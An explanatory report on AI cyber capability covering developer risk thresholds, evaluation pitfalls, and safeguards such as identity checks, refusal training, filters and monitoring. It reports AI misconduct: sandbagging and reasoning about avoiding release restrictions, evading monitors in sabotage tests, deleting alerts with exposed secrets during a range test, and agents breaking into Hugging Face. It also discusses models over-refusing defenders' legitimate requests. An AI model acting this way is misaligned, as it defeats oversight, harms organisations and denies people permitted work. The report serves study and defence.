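Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, although the scores alone might suggest that the models readily complied with requests to help with attacks and were fairly capable of doing so. The models sped up known techniques a little, but they didn't greatly reduce costs or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack.

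That verdict is a judgement, because the framework has no numbers or weights for combining its factors. Another assessor could accept every score in the table and still call the risk low or high. The questions also didn't cover getting into a network or moving between machines, two stages where help might matter a great deal.

### What 2026 changed

The case study's measurements of ability are out of date. Its models answered about half of the questions correctly, whereas by 2026 models were completing whole attacks on simulated networks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected improvement, and wrote that they would worry more if a downloadable model without safety training became much more accurate, or if attackers could automate the work that follows a break-in. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has since finished The Last Ones range once in ten attempts. The range covers much of the work they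 were worried about, although it isn't the test they had in mind.

The finding that models did not allow attacks on a much larger scale has also weakened. Attackers have plainly found reasons to use models. The extortion campaign run with Claude Code may have affected at least 17 organisations, and the Russian espionage group automated the rebuilding of its malware.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered the objection that capability tests are useful as an early warning even if they don't measure risk. Tests of exploit writing did give some warning, because they revealed partial skills before models could write complete exploits. But the group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude to break into real organisations before any model had finished The Last Ones, so a defender who waited for that result would have been warned too late.

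Judging the risk still requires comparing what attackers achieve with a model and without one. Neither the Russian group's thefts nor the break-ins in Mexico show how much the attackers would have achieved without a model. Better scores can't show this either, because they measure only what happens with a model.

### Measuring what a model adds

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article by an intern at the Washington think tank, sets out what an evaluation of dangerous abilities should establish:

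- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
- the attacker, and the resources they already have;
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain;
- whether the same ability also helps defenders.

According to the article, an attacker needs enough money, skill and access to cause the harmful outcome. A criminal gang starts with more of these than a novice does, and a language model supplies some of what is missing. The same model can therefore enable one attacker to cause the harm and leave another well short, so a single danger score for the model would be misleading.

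CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. The uplift studies it describes come from biology, and they show how much the choice of task matters. In one, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with a model would have. But in a trial where 153 people did laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the several stages of the work.

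A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, so the gap between a good plan and a finished attack may be smaller than in biology. Researchers can also measure finished attacks directly by testing people on a cyber range, which would avoid much of the difficulty of the biology studies.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that some cyber benchmarks have included trials of human uplift on capture-the-flag challenges. These trials measure the right thing, which is how much a model improves people's performance, but only on a narrow task. DFRLab's 2023 comparison also covered only a narrow task, and it had just four participants.

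Small trials can miss a large effect. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete an attack without a model and 30% can with one. A trial with 30 people in each group would produce a statistically significant difference only about half the time. A result of "no significant uplift" from a trial of that size is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't help novices carry out attacks.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

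Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows what damage it will do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles this by describing in advance the abilities that would create a risk of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two levels for cyber ability:

- High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically.
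- Critical: a model with tools can, "without human intervention", find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Alternatively, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a given level. Experts may then investigate further. An internal group reviews all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

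Neither level depends on whether a model can write ordinary malware. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) separates sustained campaigns that could cause severe harm from conventional abuse, which includes basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. A model below High may therefore still be able to write malicious programs.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

In December 2025, OpenAI decided that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex did not have High cybersecurity capability. Seven weeks later, it treated the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. It used the same reasoning for both decisions. OpenAI had studied past incidents of severe harm and concluded that each required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested these skills with professional capture-the-flag challenges, a cyber range and CVE-Bench, respectively. OpenAI's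 *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range, scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
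| Irregular: evading defences | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the test of consistency. The two models' scores on that test, 87% and 90%, differ by about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, run three times each), which is well within what chance would produce. If the pass mark was a score on this test, it lay somewhere between those two scores.

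The range results are better evidence of a change. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of four newly added scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed. In one of them, it worked out for itself that a server was running a modified program, found a copy and exploited it. But a pass required only one success in 16 tries, so 12 passes don't show that the model succeeds consistently either. The model also solved none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

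OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive proof. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it without that caveat as "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

A precaution can make sense even if the model is probably below the threshold. Let p be the probability that a model really is High, C the cost of extra safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth having when:

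p × H > C

If the harm a precaution would prevent is 50 times the burden it imposes, the precaution is justified at any probability above 2%. The February decision therefore shows that OpenAI took seriously the possibility that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate attacks on hardened targets, but not that the model could do so.

### GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI used the same cautious wording about Astra, writing that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

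By then OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because they were saturated, so it judged Astra largely on other evidence. Besides the exploit benchmarks, its experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI reports that Astra's browser exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. This goes further than the final stage of ExploitBench, which amounts to taking over a single tab. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

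These results closely match the first condition for Critical, except in scope. The framework requires exploits for "many" critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. Extending the finding to many systems is a judgement, though a reasonable one given the success on two such difficult targets.

The amount of human help is also unclear. The framework specifies that no human intervenes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to step in occasionally.

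OpenAI needed to show only that one of the two conditions was met. The evidence for the second condition, carrying out novel attacks from beginning to end, is more mixed. Astra did not succeed against Irregular's "fully hardened" targets, but it later solved AISI's Zero Energy range.

### Thresholds at other developers

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies developers had published by January 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had no numbered cyber level. It described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and gave new exploit chains, complex malware and large, stealthy intrusions as examples. These examples correspond roughly to the most sophisticated forms of the three meanings of "write malware".

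Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its threshold at "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This comes closest to what Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted, because it covers both the help a model adds and the harm that results. It is also the hardest threshold to test. An evaluator can watch a model exploit a browser, but has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and what they would have done without it.

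A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. For example, a model that can automate attacks skilled criminals already carry out cheaply might reach OpenAI's High level on ability alone, but add too little harm to reach Google's threshold.

Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched company network, and works back to the abilities an attacker would need. For that takeover, it names the ability to reliably solve complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. The outcome is well defined, but these challenges are a poor test of it, since models can solve them long before they can take over a defended network.

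Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds based on capability alone and propose using Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. An evaluator could enter a new test result and see how much it changes the estimated chance of a successful attack. Someone still has to estimate the other inputs, such as how many criminals would adopt the model, and good data on those is scarce.

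### Why a score may be too low

These judgements depend on accurate scores. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on ability, because attackers may later find better tools or prompts. Simply telling a model to continue can also raise its score. When GPT-5.3-Codex stopped or asked for a hint, Irregular told it to keep going, as a determined attacker would, instead of recording a failure.

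Refusals lower scores too. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures, 75% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, Astra's score rose from 48% to 63% after OpenAI corrected for refusals. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block a request, also lower scores if evaluators leave them on.

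A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform without OpenAI's monitors noticing, in tests that pushed it to evade them. This doesn't show that Astra hid its ability in the cyber tests, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have faked it. In its framework, OpenAI calls for better methods of drawing out a model's full ability in such cases, or for a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have achieved.

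### Why a score may be too high

Hints can make a model's score overstate its ability. Earlier OpenAI models solved the range scenario with the modified server program only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. A report that left this out would have wrongly implied that they had the skill GPT-5.3-Codex later showed without help.

Contamination affects exploit tests as well as capture-the-flag challenges. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but received full credit for exploiting a different public flaw that it recalled. OpenAI concluded that Astra's score of 100% might be inflated. On newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, the latter an OpenAI figure reported in a commentary on the launch. Part of Astra's drop may come from a difference in scoring. On the original test, OpenAI combined five attempts per flaw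 and gave credit for partial progress, while it describes the newer results as rates of code execution.

Mistakes in a test's setup can let a model pass without the skill being tested. In two range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed. In one, it used them to delete the alerts it had set off and then took the flag. OpenAI fixed the service and ran both scenarios again. The model found the intended flaw in one and failed the other. Its earlier success in the scenario it later failed showed a skill attackers need, but it didn't show that the model could evade the defences OpenAI meant to test.

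### Which model, and which test

A score applies to one version of a model under particular conditions. Irregular tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex, not exactly the one OpenAI released. OpenAI gave Astra special access for its exploit tests, so the scores indicate what an approved user, or someone who got around the restrictions, might achieve. OpenAI also warns that the scores for older models in the Astra system card may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

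The test also changes. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 73% of OpenAI's range scenarios in December 2025 and 53% in February 2026. It passed eight scenarios both times, but OpenAI had added four harder ones, all of which it failed. Someone who compared GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% with the December figure would see a gain of seven points, but the gain on the same 15 scenarios was 27 points.

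## Safeguards meant to stop models writing malicious code

A developer can still sell a model that writes exploits, as OpenAI does with Astra, if the developer can keep attackers from using most of that skill. Developers try to do this by checking who is asking, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts for misuse.

Code for attack often looks like code for defence or routine administration, so these safeguards depend on inferring a person's purpose from context. A program that lists every computer on a network can help an administrator keep an inventory or an intruder choose a target. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a harder case, in which someone asks for a Mac tool that reads a browser's cookies, the files that keep people logged in to websites, without the usual permission prompt.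 The same request could come from a thief or from a tester hired to try to break into a company's laptops.

Attackers can misuse whole products in the same way. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a November 2026 FBI advisory warning that attackers were using AI agents built for security testing to attack South Korean financial institutions and other targets.

A safeguard can fail by helping an attacker or by blocking a defender, and making it stricter usually makes the first error less common and the second more common. OpenAI accepts that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all cyber misuse without severely harming defensive work.

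### Who may use the model

Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, through Project Glasswing, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the model's system card. In September 2026, Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to anyone and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Both have the same trained parameters, so any difference in what they will do for a user comes from the safeguards.

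At launch, Mythos 5.1 was not yet part of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals looser safeguards. Anthropic recommended that these professionals use Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as the Mythos models but is much worse at exploiting them. The delay therefore had little effect on defenders who only needed to find flaws, but a much larger effect on those who needed to prove that a flaw was exploitable.

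Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, which gives many defenders some of the model's benefit without letting them prompt it freely.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, and since August it has had two tiers:

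- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual cyber filters. It is meant for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins.
- Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, which also refuse less. It is meant for authorised exploit development and for testing systems with their owners' permission.

Individual applicants have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Members who don't use one return to the ordinary level of access. OpenAI also limits high-risk tools to approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, the model it added to Daybreak Red in November, according to Business Today's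 *An AI model that can hack?*.

An identity check can establish who someone is and perhaps where they work, but not what they will do with the model. An approved employee may turn against their employer, and applicants can lie. The North Korean workers whom Anthropic described in 2025 used false identities to get remote programming jobs, fooling employers who had a strong reason to check.

The checks can also shut out honest people. A student or a hobbyist who reports flaws in their spare time may have no employer to vouch for them. Even approved users can get unexpected safety messages, because approval applies to particular accounts and projects. On a help page, OpenAI asks members who get these messages to check that they are working in the approved organisation and the right project.

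### Trained refusal

During training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. The trained model then answers or refuses based on the conversation and any files it has read. It can't check with the company that supposedly ordered a security test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify.

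Anthropic measures both kinds of error with 122 prompts for its coding agent, Claude Code. Half are malicious, such as requests for help creating malware, and half are sensitive but allowed, such as requests to test a website for flaws. Each model answered every prompt ten times, with no filters.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Allowed requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
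| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and helped with the most allowed ones, which is consistent with a looser boundary for refusal. But the test had only 61 malicious prompts, so Opus 5's shortfall of about seven percentage points is roughly four prompts. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 while helping with more of the allowed ones, so models can also differ in how well they distinguish malicious requests from allowed ones. Like other tests of compliance, this one doesn't show whether any of the malicious code would have worked.

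Developers can change which requests a model refuses without retraining it. Anthropic starts every conversation on its own website with standing instructions. In a broader test covering 16 kinds of harm, these instructions raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless answers to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. They also raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from zero to 0.34%.

OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting past a login. It counted how often each model did as asked:

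| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters but raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test must come from training. A defender who joins Daybreak Blue will get little extra help with exploits, although the tier may make a large difference to everyday work that the filters would have blocked.

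OpenAI has good reason to refuse such requests from strangers, so these figures don't measure wrongful refusal. GPT-5.5-Cyber's result comes closer to measuring it, because OpenAI offered that model only to people it had approved for this kind of work. The model still failed to complete more than two-fifths of the requests. Security researchers complained that it kept refusing, and OpenAI trained the next version to refuse less.

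### Filters on requests and answers

Filters are separate programs that examine a conversation and can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Anthropic uses two stages for Fable 5.1. First, a small program called a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags any conversation that appears to be about cybersecurity. A second language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained this second model mainly on long tasks carried out by agents, because it considers such tasks the main route to widespread abuse.

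OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 have a similar structure, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust. A fast filter picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower model trained to reason about safety then judges them. For Sol and the second-strongest model in the family, OpenAI added a check on the model's activations that can pause an answer while another check determines whether the answer should continue.

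When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. A defender who sets off the filters by mistake gets a weaker answer but may still get some help. An attacker gets no more than Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway, but that could still be useful, because Opus 4.8 wrote two working exploits from 18 Firefox patches in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic also uses a rule of thumb to judge a request's purpose. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the filters block the same search in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule can stop a company from checking a product it bought without the source code, and Anthropic accepts that some blocked requests will be innocent. It can also allow an attacker's search,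 because anyone can read the source code of open-source programs, including much of the software that runs the internet.

Fable 5.1's filters flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's own test. They blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but more than the filters on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for those two models because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

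In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, the filters for cybersecurity and biology switched 60% of Fable 5's runs to an older model but only 23% of Fable 5.1's. The material did contain attacks, so these percentages aren't rates of wrongful blocking.

Measuring wrongful blocking is difficult because someone has to establish which requests were innocent. Anthropic took a sample of real security-related conversations and used a language model to classify each as purely defensive or not. Like the filter, that model had to infer purpose from text, so the test will miss any mistakes that both make.

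### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if malicious requests are rare. Take a hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Malicious requests flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
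- Share of flagged requests that are malicious: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests is malicious. For half to be malicious, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

A second check greatly reduces the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews the 10,094 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The service would then block about 90 malicious requests and 500 harmless ones, so about 15% of blocked requests would be malicious. It would miss five more attacks but block about 9,500 fewer harmless requests. The slower model would run on only 1% of traffic, which helps explain why developers first use a filter that needs less computing power.

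The share of flagged requests that are malicious also depends on who is asking. If 100 of 1,000 requests from accounts already under suspicion were malicious, the original filter would flag 95 of those 100 and only 9 harmless requests. This supports OpenAI's decision to train Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. Malicious requests should be rarer among approved defenders than among strangers who ask the same things, so nearly everything a filter blocked for defenders would be legitimate work. This is a reason to remove filters for them, as Daybreak Blue does, provided that the identity checks work.

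### Monitoring and account bans

A filter usually judges one conversation, while monitoring can cover an account's activity over weeks. Ten requests that each look like ordinary system administration may form a clear pattern when someone reads them together. If investigators conclude that a customer is attacking people, the developer can close the account, warn the victims and use what it learned to improve the filters.

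Bans also limit how often an attacker can try. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a series of repeated attempts. Astra did better on this test than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI ran the test without filters, so it measured only trained refusal.

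The main weakness of monitoring is that it often catches attackers too late. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic disclosed its campaign. A banned attacker can come back under another name unless the developer checks identities. Investigators can also ban a security tester by mistake, because a tester's normal work looks like an attack from beginning to end.

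OpenAI also monitors its models for harmful actions that no user has asked for. It tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face breach, and the monitoring now covers everything Astra does with tools, in-house and for customers. Inside OpenAI, the system can alert staff, who can stop the work. But when OpenAI asked Astra to carry out sabotage tasks and avoid detection, the model sometimes evaded the monitors.

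The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Daybreak Red members face few refusals, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring for them than for the public.

### Tests by outsiders

People have got around the safeguards on many models, both in tests and in real attacks. Three outside organisations tried to do so with Fable 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published summaries of their results:

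- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no method that worked across all tasks.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios. It also asked 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use, and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

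These are good results, but 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a state-backed group could spend far longer. The qualification "alone" is also important, because four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended with an exploit that Fable 5.1 had contributed to. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs worked under contract to Anthropic, which also wrote the summaries. Anthropic concluded that getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

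Government testers have less reason to please a developer. OpenAI gave the US and UK institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its safeguards and abilities, but the company's announcement came before any results.

### Open-weight models

None of these safeguards is secure once someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer can't check who is using the model or see what they ask. The user can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

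Two partial controls remain. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent them from hosting companies, which can check customers and filter requests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set security requirements for these companies as well as for developers. A developer can also remove material about hacking from the training data, as Beam's developer did. Beam still had some offensive skill, so removing the material reduces the skill at best, and a user could try to restore it with further training.

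How much this matters depends on how good the models are. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held and the lag was measured on similar tasks, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open-weight models could.

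The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the task. Kimi K3 has taken over a small simulated network but couldn't complete a browser exploit on ExploitBench. An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards will attempt anything but still can't write the hardest exploits. Until open-weight models catch up, restrictions on the best closed models keep most attackers from getting that ability.

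### The dispute over defenders' access

Many defenders have met high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November, some security researchers were also complaining that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch.

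They have a point, since Sol completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests even with Blue access. But the attacker's model may accept a request and still fail at it, while a defender with Blue access has a stronger model that will do many other useful tasks. Defenders are at the greatest disadvantage in work that a weaker model can already do and the stronger one refuses. This disadvantage will grow if open-weight models get better at exploits while Blue's limits stay the same.

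Defenders sometimes need exploits for their own work. A company with hundreds of reported flaws can't fix them all at once, and working exploits show which ones are urgent. They also let the company confirm that a patch works.

OpenAI's main argument for wider access is that defenders have a "defender's window", a short period in which their models are better than attackers' models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes what some defenders have done in that window. The EU's cyber agency found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and all four now have fixes. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of a common make of router. The maker released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

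In a wider European review of 27 software projects, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the figure combines results from more than one developer's models. OpenAI chose these examples to promote its own programme, and none of them shows what the same teams would have found with an ordinary model or older tools.

The scale of OpenAI's own work with GPT-6 Cyber is the best evidence for the value of restricted models. The model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. Business Today reports that it also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, more cautiously calls the 948 potential issues for which OpenAI prepared patches, and puts the cost of the bug hunt at $1.2 million. If that sum covered only the Linux work, each issue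 cost about $1,270.

The same results also support restricting access. A criminal with GPT-6 Cyber could have found many of those flaws and kept quiet about them. OpenAI also acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards can do harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their users didn't intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test them fully. Every organisation that gets such a model has to contain it, and OpenAI failed to do so despite having far more experience than most of its customers.

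Restricting access does further harm if it favours large organisations. Big companies and national agencies can get through an approval process and pay for long model runs, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle to do either. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits, but a subsidy doesn't supply people who know how to use the model.

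A head start of four to seven months helps only if, in that time, defenders can find the flaw, write a patch and get it installed before attackers turn the patch into an exploit. Turning a patch into an exploit cost about $2,000 in Xiao and colleagues' Windows tests. If a company takes a year to install updates, finding its flaws sooner may make it less safe.

Slow patching already seems to be a large part of the problem. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and many of the weaknesses involved were already known, according to Eurasia Review. For known weaknesses, defenders may get more from models that help them test and install fixes than from a restricted model that finds flaws. The filters on public models are increasingly meant to allow that work.
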